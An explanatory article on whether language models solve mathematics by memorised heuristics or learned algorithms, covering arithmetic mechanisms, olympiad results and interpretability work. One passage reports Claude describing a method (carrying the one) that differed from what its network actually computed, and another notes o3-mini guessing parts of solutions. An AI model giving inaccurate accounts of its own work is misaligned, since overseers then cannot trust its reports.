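# Memorised heuristics and learned algorithms in AI mathematics: does success at competition problems carry over to harder mathematics?

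## What is the difference between a memorised heuristic and a learned algorithm?

In training, a neural network can acquire both memorised heuristics and learned algorithms for answering mathematical questions. A heuristic is a stored rule that links a recognisable feature of a problem to a move or an answer, and it works only where that feature is a good guide. An algorithm is a sequence of steps that gives the right result for every input of a given kind, including inputs larger or more unusual than any in the training data. Both can produce correct answers to the same exam, and for several years mathematicians and computer scientists have argued over which of them explains the rising mathematics scores of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

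Such a model develops its mathematical methods during training, and nobody writes them by hand. Developers give a network with a very large number of adjustable weights an enormous body of text and have it predict each next word. An automatic process then shifts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on the inner workings of one of its models, notes that the resulting strategies are opaque even to the developers. Training on a text containing "36 + 59 = 95" makes the answer 95 more probable without favouring any particular way of calculating it.

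### Three ways to add two numbers

The crudest way to do addition is verbatim memorisation, which means storing particular problems with their answers. This is close to how language model researchers commonly use the word "memorisation". *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), for example, defines it as the tendency to generate exact copies of training samples. An addition table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Each further digit multiplies its size by a hundred, so a table for numbers of up to twenty digits would need 10^40 entries.

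A set of rules takes far less room. Suppose a network holds three of them. A number in the upper thirties plus a number in the upper fifties comes to somewhere between 90 and 98. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. An even number plus an odd number is odd. No single rule gives the answer to 36 + 59, but each raises the score of some candidates, and only 95 gets a higher score from all three. This is called a bag of heuristics, a collection of separate rules whose effects add up to an answer without a single procedure behind them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reported finding such a bag in four language models, with rules about as simple as these.

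In column addition, which children learn at school, you start with the rightmost column, add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total is ten or more. You then move one column to the left and repeat until no columns are left. For 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and the tens add up to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. The steps are the same however long the numbers are.

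Suppose that training covered only one- and two-digit numbers, and the question is 3,636 + 5,959. The table has no entry for it. The rules in the bag about endings still correctly show that the answer ends in 5, but the range rule doesn't cover numbers this large, so the bag can't determine the answer's size. Column addition continues through two more columns and gives 9,595. Researchers call a question out of distribution when it differs from the training examples in a stated respect, which here is length. A question that resembles the training examples is in distribution.

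Some heuristics fail less visibly. Language models write numbers from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so a model that answers immediately must produce the first digit before it has worked out any carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed that the models they studied use a shortcut, predicting the carry from only the next column to the right. The model assumes a carry if the digits in that column add up to 10 or more, assumes none if they add up to 8 or less, and guesses if they add up to 9. This rule gives the correct first digit for 147 + 293. For 147 + 255, it gets the first digit wrong half the time, because the middle digits add up to 9 and the carry depends on the units.

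Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the short cut should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, counting the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. (With random digits, a sum of 9 turns up one time in ten, which gives 95%.) Both figures are close to what they measured in two small models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which got the first digit right in 94.6% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. On three-digit sums, then, the short cut's results look very much like those of a full addition algorithm. But every extra column is another chance to guess wrong. A model that used the rule at each column, with 95% accuracy per column, would get a whole twenty-digit sum right fewer than four times in ten.

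Some small networks trained only on addition can add longer numbers than they saw in training, while others can't. The one in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) learned sums of up to seven digits but failed at eight. The networks in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) used a better way of marking each digit's position and a different layout for the sums. After training on up to 40 digits, they reached over 98% accuracy at 100 digits, but success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) reports that a single tiny network, trained on two-digit sums with a method designed for the purpose, scored perfectly on numbers of up to a thousand digits.

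The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can at least represent a procedure for addition. *ALTA* (2024) converted an addition program directly into a transformer's weights, without any training, and the result made no mistakes on a sample of numbers of up to 50 digits. This does not show whether ordinary training would find those weights.

### Why test scores cannot tell them apart

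The three methods are points on a scale, and they can be mixed. Column addition, for example, relies on a small table of memorised sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15. Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics "somewhere in the middle", between memorisation and a robust algorithm, because the rules are memorised but cover many sums that may never have appeared in the model's training data. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied a model that had memorised wrong answers, and found that the parts of the network that did the general computation appeared to be a subset of the parts that produced the memorised answers.

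*Generalization or Memorization* (2025) argues that the two are distinct solutions rather than points on a scale, and that a model switches between them unpredictably. On either view, a single model can recall one answer and compute the next, so the useful question is what it does on a given type of problem, not which kind of model it is.

A high score on familiar problems doesn't show whether a model has memorised heuristics or learned an algorithm, because a big enough lookup table, a good enough collection of heuristics and a correct procedure can all score near 100%. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this with language rather than mathematics in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained the same network 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers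 then tested them on a simple case that a shallow rule about shared words gets wrong. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this case ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the copies had learned different things despite their similar scores on the standard test.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) note in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition that asks only for final answers. The larger o3 scored slightly lower. On one of the paper's own tasks, which requires proofs in a bare logical notation where remembered mathematics is of little help, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. The gap shows that the two models differ in a way their AIME scores did not reveal. It does not show that one uses heuristics and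 the other an algorithm, since a model that reasons well can also make mistakes in an unfamiliar notation.

The same caution applies to any out-of-distribution test. A person who understands column addition will still make a mistake somewhere in a 500-digit sum, so a wrong answer may come from careless execution of the right method.

### What surrounds the model

Most current systems write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard problem. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, which lets the model compute in many successive steps, much as paper lets a person do a sum too long to do in their head.

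The text a model writes is not reliable evidence of the method it used. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 without written steps, it described carrying the one. But inside the network, they had seen one path estimate the total while another worked out the last digit.

The second addition is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. After the training on text, the model attempts many problems, an automatic check accepts or rejects each result, and the training reinforces whatever led to the accepted ones. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the mathematician Yang-Hui He lists this method among the main ingredients of what he calls a recent phase transition in mathematical ability, along with longer computation when answering a question and teams of models that check one another. The check applies to the result, so the training rewards both heuristics and general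 procedures when their results pass.

Checking a numerical answer takes only a simple comparison. A proof can be checked with Lean, a programming language. The mathematician or model writes each definition and each line of the argument as code, and Lean rejects the code if any step doesn't follow. According to He, the theorem is correct if the code compiles and faithfully represents the problem. However, Lean checks only the code, and an accompanying written paper may argue differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this mismatch in one of OpenAI's proofs.

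The best-known test of these methods has been the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Contestants work on six problems over two sittings of four and a half hours each. Graders expect full proofs and award up to seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42. According to He, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, which is silver-medal standard, and 35 in 2025, which is gold.

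### What "harder" means

Whether olympiad success carries over to harder mathematics depends on what makes the mathematics harder. There are three senses in which a problem can be qualitatively harder than the ones a model has mastered, and the later sections use all three.

A harder problem may use the same idea but need more steps. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems built to separate kinds of difficulty, gives the example of counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and then those of a twelve-sided figure.

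It may need a rarer technique, one that exists but that familiar problems of the type do not call for. Another pair of problems from Sun and colleagues asks how many words one can form from a stock of letters. With a few letters it is easy enough to list the cases and add them up. For a word of any length *n* it is better to count every arrangement as if the letters were unlimited, and then subtract those that use too many of one letter. Plenty of textbooks teach this, but a model that has only practised listing cases has had no reason to reach for it. (Sun and colleagues also have a category for problems that combine skills learned separately. Such a problem may be harder in either of these two senses.)

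It may also need a concept that does not yet exist. Gauss noticed in the 1790s, from tables of prime numbers, that the number of primes up to *x* is roughly *x* divided by its logarithm. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin did not prove this until 1896, and He's explanation is that their method required complex analysis, which Cauchy and Riemann had to create first. This third sense is the hardest to apply confidently, because a concept that seems necessary may be only one of several ways to reach a proof. In 1949, Selberg and Erdős published proofs of the same theorem that avoid complex analysis.

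An algorithm like column addition helps only with the first sense. It can add numbers of any length but can't prove anything about them. No equivalent algorithm for finding proofs is both general and fast. A computer could in principle list all possible Lean proofs in order of length and eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one, but for interesting theorems this would take far too long. Every practical prover, human or machine, needs some way to choose where to look. So when people ask whether a model has learned a general procedure for mathematics, they must mean a fallible one, something like an ability to break up a problem, try an approach, detect that it has failed and try another, even on families of problems the model hasn't met before.

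### Two questions

There are therefore two questions: whether a model succeeds on harder mathematics, and what kind of learning enables it to do so. Researchers can test performance by posing problems and checking the proofs. Identifying the mechanism requires other evidence, which they can gather by examining the network's internals, altering problems in controlled ways or tracing what was in the training data.

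In 2025 many people treated how a model works and how well it performs as the same question. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that year in Scientific American that chatbots tended to be right on standard topics and "subtly wrong at the cutting edge", and that research problems can take nine years where olympiad problems take hours. Her essay, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, also describes a language model as at its core a predictor of the next word. There she uses a claim about mechanism as a reason to doubt performance.

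In 2026 AI systems settled major open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community certified that proof in November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The question of whether AI can solve harder mathematics therefore now has a different answer from the one many gave in 2025. Whether it does so with memorised heuristics or learned algorithms is still open, because certifying that a proof is correct doesn't show how the model found it.

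## How could stored patterns solve olympiad problems and still fail on research problems?

A bag of heuristics can compute 36 + 59 because several simple rules all favour the same number. An olympiad problem needs a proof, often a page or more of connected steps, so anyone who thinks models solve these problems from stored patterns has to explain how the patterns combine into a proof.

In the usual explanation, the solver recognises a problem's pattern family, the group of problems that share its solving idea. It retrieves moves that tend to work on that family and combines a few of them. It then checks the result and tries other moves if there is a gap. Such a solver can handle problems that nobody has posed before, but only with moves it has already stored.

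The mathematician Terence Tao has described something close to this. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports that he uses the term for the ability to solve complex problems with partly improvised methods, which may be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on training data. He thinks these methods can still succeed when strict tests filter out the wrong results. His claim is about how the systems work, and he still uses them. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) describes how he moved from cautious experiments to regular use in his research.

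Olympiad problems suit a solver that relies on stored patterns because they have known solutions of moderate length and draw on a limited syllabus. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, wrote before the 2025 olympiad that the easier problems require little more than careful proof-writing and a good command of competition-level school mathematics. The harder ones add abstraction (deriving general truths about the objects in the problem), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (the number of steps). Existing techniques may not be enough to solve a research problem.

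### One family, several invariants

Suppose you write the whole numbers from 1 to 2026 on a blackboard. In each move, you erase two numbers and write their difference in their place. After 2,025 moves, one number remains. Is it odd or even?

There are too many orders of play to try them all. But anyone who has trained for olympiads will recognise this type of problem, in which you can repeat a move in any order and must find where the process ends. The stored advice for this type is to look for an invariant, a quantity that the move never changes. Here the invariant is the parity of the sum (whether it is odd or even). Replacing *a* and *b* by *a* − *b* lowers the sum by 2*b*, which is even, so the parity stays the same. The sum starts at 2,053,351, which is odd, so the last number is odd.

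If the move instead replaces *a* and *b* with *a* + *b* + *ab*, the old invariant no longer works. For example, 1 and 3 add up to 4, but the move turns them into 7. However, *a* + *b* + *ab* is one less than (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1), so if you add 1 to every number on the board and multiply the results, the product never changes. It starts at 2 × 3 × … × 2027, which is written 2027!, so the last number is 2027! − 1.

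A solver that had stored only "check the parity of the sum" would fail on the second problem, but one that had stored "look for an invariant", with a list of quantities to try, could find the product by trial and error. The range of problems that stored patterns can solve therefore depends a good deal on how abstract the patterns are.

The 2026 olympiad opened with a problem from the same family. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) describes a board holding 2026 whole numbers greater than 1. Each move takes two numbers that are still greater than 1 and replaces them with their greatest common divisor (the largest number that divides both) and their least common multiple divided by that divisor. Contestants had to prove that exactly one number greater than 1 remains at the end, and that its value doesn't depend on the order of the moves. If the board held only 16 and 64, the moves would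 give 16 and 4, then 4 and 4, then 4 and 1.

Neither of the earlier invariants helps. Chen's solution looks at each prime separately and records its exponent in each number. In the small example, the exponents of 2 are 4 and 6, then 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 0. Each pair has greatest common divisor 2, so the last number has to be 2^2, or 4. Chen remarks that this is essentially Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors, applied to 2026 numbers. A solver that had stored both Euclid's method and the advice about invariants would only need to combine them.

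Some problems need a quantity that nobody has defined yet. In 1900 David Hilbert asked whether two flat-faced solids with the same volume can always be turned into each other by cutting one into finitely many flat-faced pieces and reassembling them. This looks like another member of the family, with cutting and reassembling as the permitted move. Volume is the obvious invariant, but it cannot distinguish a cube from a regular tetrahedron of equal volume. Hilbert's student Max Dehn settled the question soon afterwards by defining a new quantity, which combines the length of each edge with the angle between the two faces that meet there. Cutting and reassembling leaves this quantity unchanged, and it differs between the cube and the tetrahedron, so neither can be turned into the other this way.

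Before Dehn, "look for an invariant" was good advice, but the invariant needed was not yet known. People who expected olympiad success not to carry over thought research requires steps like Dehn's much more often than competitions do.

### A toy model of missing techniques

The same gap between olympiad and research performance can appear even when the research problems need no new concepts. A store of techniques may have a few small gaps, and a longer proof is more likely to need a missing technique. A toy model, which assumes that the steps of a proof are independent, illustrates how strong this effect could be.

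Suppose a proof needs *k* steps, each with its own technique. The solver has each technique stored with probability *c* and, if so, carries out that step correctly with probability *r*. The solver makes *n* attempts, and a reliable checker such as Lean accepts any correct proof. The probability that all *k* techniques are stored is c^k. If they are, a single attempt succeeds with probability r^k, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − r^k)^n. The overall probability of success is therefore c^k[1 − (1 − r^k)^n].

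With *c* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, this gives:

| Attempts | Proof of 3 steps | Proof of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 85.7% | 21.2% |
| No limit | 85.7% | 21.5% |

Retries can fix slips, because each attempt is a new chance to get every step right, but they can't supply a technique the solver lacks. More attempts push the part of the formula in square brackets towards 1 but leave c^k unchanged. If the solver has 95% of the techniques needed for both short and long problems, its success rate can't exceed about 0.86 on 3-step problems or 0.21 on 30-step problems, so it would do well on the short ones and poorly on the long ones.

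The steep fall depends on the independence assumption, which is probably wrong because techniques cluster by field. If the store covered 95% of fields completely and the rest not at all, and each proof stayed within one field, the ceiling would be 95% at any proof length. Theorems also tend to have more than one proof. If a theorem had ten 30-step proofs, each with the table's 21% chance of being fully covered, independently of the others, the ceiling would rise from 21% to about 91%.

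The ceiling changes most if the solver can derive techniques it lacks. If it can derive half of them, the chance of having each technique rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the ceiling for 30 steps more than doubles, to 0.47. If it can derive nine in ten, the ceiling is 0.86, the same as for 3 steps without derivation.

If each new attempt gives the solver another chance to derive the techniques it lacks, its overall chance of success keeps rising toward certainty, and the only limit is how many attempts it can make. Suppose a proof needs two missing techniques, the solver has a 1 in 100 chance of deriving each one on any attempt, and it makes no slips. If it must derive both in the same attempt, it will need about 10,000 attempts on average. If it can save the first technique and continue from there, it will need about 200. Missing techniques therefore set a hard limit only for a solver whose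 store is fixed.

### What mathematicians saw in o3-mini's reasoning

For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 chains of thought by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model. The model was working on problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard questions whose answers a computer can check. It had answered 13 of the 29 correctly.

The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. They gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results on about two thirds of the traces, and it generally did decently even when the question's author had disguised the technique. Of the five parts of the process, it was good at recognising and retrieving.

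It was much weaker at going beyond what it had retrieved. One mathematician wrote that it had "a small number of its favourite ideas" and made no real progress once it had used them up. They would have expected more creative attempts from a professional in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). Another compared it to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can name many results but can't extend them. A third thought that an olympiad problem for 13- or 14-year-olds that needed a new idea might be harder for AI than an advanced computation in number theory. You would expect these weaknesses in a solver that has stored many patterns but has little ability to derive what is missing.

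Other failures look more like slips. About three quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. In one problem on partitions (ways to write a number as a sum), the model had done nearly everything right and only needed to add up its results. But only around 18% of the wrong answers, or about three out of sixteen, were very close to correct.

In a substantial minority of the correct answers, the model guessed part of the solution where the question's author had intended a derivation. In one case it found a pattern and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it. On FrontierMath, a correct final answer gets credit however the model arrived at it, whereas an olympiad grader would give such a solution at most one point out of seven.

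This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns one model and comes from a small sample that OpenAI itself ran and supplied. Each reader used their own judgement to assess creativity. A model's written account can also differ from what happens inside the network, as Anthropic found when it studied how Claude adds numbers. Ho and colleagues mention this problem but did not try to resolve it.

### How AlphaProof solved its hardest problem

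Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. According to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof uses a language model to guide its search over possible proof steps, and it trained by proving or disproving millions of problems, with each verified proof reinforcing that model.

Problem 6 was the most difficult of the three, and only five contestants got full marks on it. *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) gives the problem, which concerns functions *f* on the rational numbers such that, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of two equations holds: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take, and the answer is at most two.

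People solve this by proving general facts about *f* and building on them. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*, which follows an official solution, uses the fact that f(−f(−x)) = x for every x. It then supposes that f(x) + f(−x) takes two different nonzero values and derives a contradiction.

According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a post on the mathematics blog Lemmata, AlphaProof instead worked through a very long series of cases, applying the given property again and again until every case was closed. The post found no general facts about *f* in the proof. Epoch AI noted that the official guide for graders contains seven solutions to this problem, none of which resembles AlphaProof's.

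Even the answer came from trial and error. The original problem asks contestants to find the answer, which is 2, but *AI achieves silver medal standard* pointed out that the Lean statement AlphaProof proved already contained that number. Lemmata explains that Google's Gemini model generated on the order of a hundred candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one.

The simplest version of the stored-pattern hypothesis doesn't easily explain AlphaProof's proof, because AlphaProof did not recall a standard solution and the length of the argument didn't stop it. Lean rejects an invalid step at once, so a search can keep applying a few familiar moves for a very long time without an early mistake invalidating everything after it. Such a search is closer to a general procedure than to a heuristic, although a learned sense of which step to try next guides it. Epoch AI thought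 most mathematicians would regard this sort of grinding as a dead end for most interesting problems.

Problem 2 shows how missing a single idea can prevent a solution. The task is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a eventually stops changing as *n* grows. The key idea is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. This number has no factor in common with *a* or *b* except 1, so Euler's theorem shows that ab + 1 divides both expressions for suitable *n*. If the common divisor has stopped changing, ab + 1 must divide it for every later *n*. Choosing *n* differently then shows that ab + 1 divides both a + 1 and b + 1, which requires *a* and *b* both to be 1.

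AlphaProof found the trick by itself. Lemmata tried the problem about a dozen times with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither solved it. Lemmata then gave both models a one-line hint to consider remainders on division by ab + 1 and apply Euler's theorem. Gemini did not use the hint, but o4-mini-high wrote a valid proof. So o4-mini-high could carry out the steps and was only missing the idea, which is the distinction between *r* and *c* in the toy model. This was only one hint on one problem, though, and Lemmata suspected that a little more training might let the model find such ideas unaided.

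AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. In problem 5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can get across. The answer is three, although trying the columns one by one could take 2,023 attempts.

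This problem needs almost no mathematical background, so a large store of theorems is little help. Epoch AI ran o4-mini-high on it a hundred times, and the model never solved it. Lemmata asked the same model for 300 likely answers, and none was correct. When Lemmata gave models the correct answer and asked only for a strategy that achieves it, they still made no progress.

A hundred failures in a row would be expected if the technique were missing, but they would also happen about 37% of the time if each attempt had a 1% chance of success. The setting may have added to the difficulty. Google's team took more than a day just to express the problem in Lean, and people solve it by picturing paths across the board, which language models have been poor at.

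AlphaProof's store of patterns also changed during the contest. The system made up variations of each problem, tried to prove them, and adjusted its weights whenever it succeeded. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts this stage, which used only one problem and its variants, with the main training, which used 80 million general problems. In terms of the toy model, AlphaProof could fill holes while it worked, but this was not enough to solve problems 3 and 5.

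Experiment may also help where stored patterns fall short. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that turns olympiad combinatorics problems into games, uses simulation and reinforcement learning to find the best strategy, and translates the result back into a proof. The paper claims success on the 2024 combinatorics problems, which no earlier model or method had solved on its own. If that is right, a machine could solve these problems when it was able to experiment with them first.

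### Why five problems fell in 2025 and one did not

Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and failed on the same one. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the US team coach. The ratings go up in steps to 50 for a "brutal" problem.

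| Problem | Rating | Subject | How the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Solved, with long algebra in place of a short geometric insight |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Solved by grinding through it |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Solved by the same direct route that people take |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Solved by the same direct route that people take |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Solved by the same direct route that people take |
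| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Did not find the right answer |

Problem 3 was the hardest of the five. It concerns functions *f* on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). Because the condition holds for all *a* and *b*, you can substitute any numbers, and primes are a natural choice in a divisibility problem. Substituting them makes the problem much easier. Chen's solution uses this step, and the AI systems' proofs follow his solution with small variations.

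Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no publicly available model solved it. It asks about ways of covering a triangle of points with *n* straight lines. When *n* is 4 or more, one of the lines has to run along a side of the triangle, so removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen explains this step in a sentence. Google's and OpenAI's systems also reached it, but used paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to their lack of anything like human spatial intuition. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reported that xAI's model similarly tended to use low-level calculation.

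Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and every column of a 2025 × 2025 grid (Chen, 2025, *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*). A simple arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the best possible one uses 2,112. Finding the best arrangement takes some inventiveness, and proving that fewer tiles won't work is even harder.

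The AI systems did not get past the first of these difficulties. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* reports that one system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro got no further than 4,048. Google's entry, Deep Think, began with a false assumption about the answer and never recovered, according to a Google researcher in *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI's model declined to answer.

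Failing on problem 6 is not enough to show that a solver has only memorised heuristics, because some of the best young mathematicians in the world failed on it too. The AI systems' results seem to fit the stored-pattern hypothesis, since they solved the problems that yield to obvious moves and failed on the one that doesn't. But Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, observes that the systems tied for 27th place with 46 students, all of whom had nearly full marks on the first five problems and at most one point on the sixth.

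The contest also had no problems rated between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and Google had reported in May that Deep Think had solved one rated 30. Epoch AI concluded that the medals provided evidence of better reliability, because the models wrote five complete proofs with one submission each, but little evidence about whether the models could do anything new.

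### Who expected what

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, partly anticipated this pattern in 2022. He put the chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 at under 8%, and that forecast turned out badly. But he was more confident about which problems would be difficult. He expected machines to handle many geometry problems, inequalities and functional equations almost mechanically, and to struggle with the hardest problems, especially those of no standard type. The results of 2024 and 2025 match this expectation. AlphaProof's greatest success was a functional equation, and the failures were unusual combinatorics problems.

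After the 2025 medals, some sceptics argued online that the olympiad was a poor test of general ability. They pointed out that specialised systems had already done well at it, and that training tends to produce shortcuts where shortcuts work. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, cited the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's doubt that olympiad success would lead directly to progress in research. The piece also dismissed a prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year as "pure fantasy". That dismissal was a claim about performance, and the proofs of 2026 count against it.

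Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written about how close AI is to general intelligence, expects large gains wherever a subject has what he calls an algebraic character, which seems to mean that a system can get far by working through existing rules and concepts. He thinks such gains are weak evidence of general intelligence, while producing original mathematical concepts would be a strong sign of it. He also considers thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting a much narrower achievement than proving something new. He did not rule out new proofs, so the results of 2026 don't refute him. They would do so only if the proofs contained concepts that mathematicians went on to use.

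In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown of OpenAI emphasise how general their methods were. They say they avoided Lean and anything else specific to the contest, and relied on longer thinking time, many parallel computations and reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to check. Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, wrote of "genuinely creative proofs" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Google, by contrast, gave its model a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints for olympiad problems, according to an announcement that Willison also quoted.

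General training methods do not guarantee that a model learns a general procedure, because they can reward heuristics too. A participant in a July discussion in the Lean community (2025) argued that if the methods carried over easily to research, OpenAI should be proving open conjectures within months. That would be a fair test of how far the methods reach, but not of whether the model has learned a general procedure.

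Wei described the model in terms fairly close to the sceptics'. He said that hard combinatorics problems often need "leaps of insight", and models do better when a problem breaks into many smaller steps. But he explained the gap between olympiad problems and research mainly in terms of time. An olympiad problem takes a brilliant student about an hour and a half, and a research breakthrough takes perhaps 1,500 hours.

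### An explanation without heuristics

The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quoted after the medals, also pointed first to time, and his explanation doesn't mention stored patterns. He suggested that AI might fall short at research for many of the same reasons it falls short at other jobs: difficulty with long context (keeping a large amount of material in view), long-term planning and consistency, as well as unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He said that he did not know for sure, and that some of these obstacles might soon disappear.

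In the toy model, if *c* is 1, so that no technique is ever missing, and the solver carries out 99% of steps correctly, it will complete a 10-step proof about 90% of the time but a 1,000-step project only about once in 23,000 attempts. To an outsider, it would look just like a solver that lacks techniques, because both would do well in competitions and fail at research.

One way to tell slips from missing techniques is to increase the number of attempts and check every result. If slips are the problem, success should keep rising, though perhaps very slowly on long projects. It should level off if the solver lacks techniques and can't derive them. Researchers plot this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

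Hints give a more direct test. If a model can finish the proof once it is told the key idea, as o4-mini-high did on problem 2, it lacked the idea. If it has the idea and still fails partway through, Litt's explanation looks better. Comparing proofs of equal length, some using only common techniques and some needing a rare one, would also help. Missing techniques would make the second group harder, while trouble with planning or consistency should affect both about equally. If the same model improves without further training when it can keep notes and save proven intermediate results, it probably already had the techniques.

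One item on Litt's list, the shortage of material showing how research is done, fits both explanations. Mathematicians publish finished proofs but rarely the months of failed attempts behind them. As a result, a model might plan poorly, or it might have too few stored moves for the middle of a long project, and it would be hard to tell from outside which was the problem.

The two explanations also have different implications for the open problems that AI systems settled in 2026. If Litt was right, better planning and longer context could have been enough to solve them, and the proofs may or may not contain new ideas. The stored-pattern hypothesis is consistent with these successes only if the proofs use known techniques, or if the systems have learned to derive techniques they lack, in which case their stores are no longer fixed.

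## What have researchers found inside models that do arithmetic?

Test scores can't show whether a model is using heuristics or algorithms, so some researchers look inside the network while it calculates. Arithmetic suits this work because answers are easy to check and researchers can write down in advance the algorithms a model might have learned.

A transformer first splits its input into short pieces of text called tokens. In Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and its layers update these lists in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and neurons, which respond to some pattern in one token's list and then add something to that list. The strength of a neuron's response is called its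 activation. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token (here the equals sign) to score every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the model's most likely answer.

### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers mainly use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter to a calculation. To study 226 − 68, you run the model on a different question, such as 21 + 17, and save every part's output. You then run it on 226 − 68, but replace one part's output with the saved version. If the probability of 158 falls, or the probability of 38 rises, that part matters to the calculation. You repeat this for each part and average over many questions.

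Nikankin and colleagues did this in Llama 3 8B and 70B and in two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 questions that the model being tested answered correctly. The parts that mattered formed a circuit, the small part of a network that accounts for most of its performance on one task. In Llama 3 8B, addition, subtraction and division each needed only six attention heads, while multiplication needed twenty.

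To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every part of the model outside it with that part's average output over all the arithmetic questions, which removes information about the specific question. They measured how close the correct answer's score came to the highest score. On a scale where 0 is a model with every part averaged out and 1 is the intact model, the circuit reached 0.96 on average. It therefore accounts for about 96% of the model's performance on questions the model gets right.

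### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, it first processes each number separately. One neuron in the first layer responds to numbers over 100, such as 226. Another responds to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads, one for each number and one for the minus sign, then copy information from them to the equals sign.

The answer forms in the second half of the network. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes, which are simple separate classifiers, to predict the answer from the list of numbers the model computes at each token and layer. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

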